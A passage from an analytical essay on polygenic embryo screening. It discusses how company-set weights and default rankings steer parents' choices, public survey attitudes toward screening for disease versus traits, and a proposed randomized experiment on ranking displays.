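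Couples could pay a flat fee that doesn't depend on the number of embryos or on whether the report finds a winner. A body with nothing to sell could publish the standard weights. Herasight argues that buyers can't judge a score unless companies validate it and publish their methods, but it keeps the weights of its own intelligence score secret. Independent tools are starting to appear. *an open source repo for embryo selection* describes free software that converts polygenic scores into a table of quality-adjusted life years. Couples who use it don't have to accept a company's weights, but they still have to trust that the polygenic scores are accurate. The mother who used Herasight knew she couldn't check the numbers she was buying, and she went ahead only because three friends who knew the field gave her some reason to trust the company.

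### Too many numbers, or a default that steers

Critics of these proposals can say that separate risks will overwhelm most parents. When the Nucleus dashboard launched, Femtech Insider reported that it let parents compare up to 20 embryos on over 900 hereditary conditions. That could mean 18,000 entries, more than anyone can weigh. Gans accepts the general point and shows that when users find probabilities too hard to process, building the preferences in from the start can serve them better.

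But a single score influences which embryo parents choose. ASRM warns that a ranking presented as a directive could undermine patients' autonomy, and a tired couple will probably take the embryo at the top of the list. Replacing the score with a table doesn't solve this, because readers may pay more attention to whichever embryo is in the first row and whichever disease is in the first column. The company can't avoid influencing the choice, but it can decide how openly to do so and how easily parents can depart from its suggestion.

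For most couples, the best compromise is probably a short list of questions, with published default weights. The clinic could ask the couple to make a few comparisons, such as whether one case of schizophrenia is worse than ten cases of heart disease, before they see any results. Asking first makes it harder for them to pick a favourite and then adjust the weights to fit. The report would apply their answers, show ties, and say how far the answers would have to change before a different embryo came first. The couple with embryos A and B would read that A comes first unless they think schizophrenia is more than 15 times as bad as heart disease, which they can consider without doing any calculations.

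Some couples don't want to answer such questions. The default would better serve the Belgian patients who preferred to let professionals choose the embryo, provided that the seller doesn't set it. ASRM opposes current use but wants researchers to develop tools that combine the severity of diseases with parents' values.

People's answers to short questions may not be very meaningful. Someone who says schizophrenia is ten times as bad as heart disease might have said thirty times on another day. If a small change in the answers would reverse the order of two embryos, the report should show a tie.

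### What patients and the public want

Capalbo and colleagues report that 72 to 77 per cent of survey respondents approve of screening embryos for health conditions, but only 30 to 36 per cent approve of screening for traits. The gap of about 40 points is too large for question wording to explain, though some respondents who did not approve may have been unsure rather than opposed.

*Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) found high approval and interest among American adults, who also had serious concerns about the effects on society. In a second sample, some people saw a list of those concerns at the start and others saw it at the end. Those who saw it at the start approved less often and were more often unsure, but only slightly more of them disapproved. Many of these opinions are evidently not firm, and a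 company or a regulator could change them by choosing what people read first.

These surveys are a fair guide to what a default ranking should contain. A ranking that covers disease and leaves out height, looks and intelligence would match what most respondents accept. But a majority's dislike of trait selection doesn't show that a couple are wrong to want it, so the surveys are a poor guide to what a couple may add to the default. They also don't measure how the public would weigh one disease against another. Most respondents have no frozen embryos, and patients' views may differ, especially after years of treatment, when they would welcome a baby whatever its predicted IQ.

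### An experiment on ranking displays

Before involving any patients, researchers could use invented embryos to measure how much a default ranking steers people's choices. They would show embryos A and B to people considering IVF, randomly assigned to three groups. The first group would see a health score that counts schizophrenia 10 times as heavily as heart disease, which ranks A first. The second would see a score that counts it 20 times as heavily, which ranks B first. The third would see only the risks, with the embryos in random order. All three groups would receive the same facts about the two diseases.

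If people judged for themselves, about the same share would choose A in all three groups. If 70 per cent chose A in the first group and 45 per cent in the second, the default would have changed the choice of about a quarter of people. With about 170 people in each group, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15-point difference. A fourth group could answer the short questions, see a ranking built from their own answers, and answer the questions again two weeks later. If many people's answers changed enough to reverse the order, rankings built from parents' own weights would reflect their lasting preferences less well than they appear to.

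A later trial could randomly assign displays to couples who are already having their embryos scored, in places where that is legal. The researchers would record which embryo each couple transferred first, whether they understood the size of the differences, how many embryos they left unused, and whether the woman went through another egg collection. A display that shows ties should reduce the number of unused embryos and repeat egg collections, and the case for it would be much weaker if it didn't.

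The experiment could show whether couples are deciding for themselves how heavily to weight schizophrenia against heart disease, or accepting a company's weighting, though it couldn't show whether schizophrenia should count 10 times or 20 times as much.
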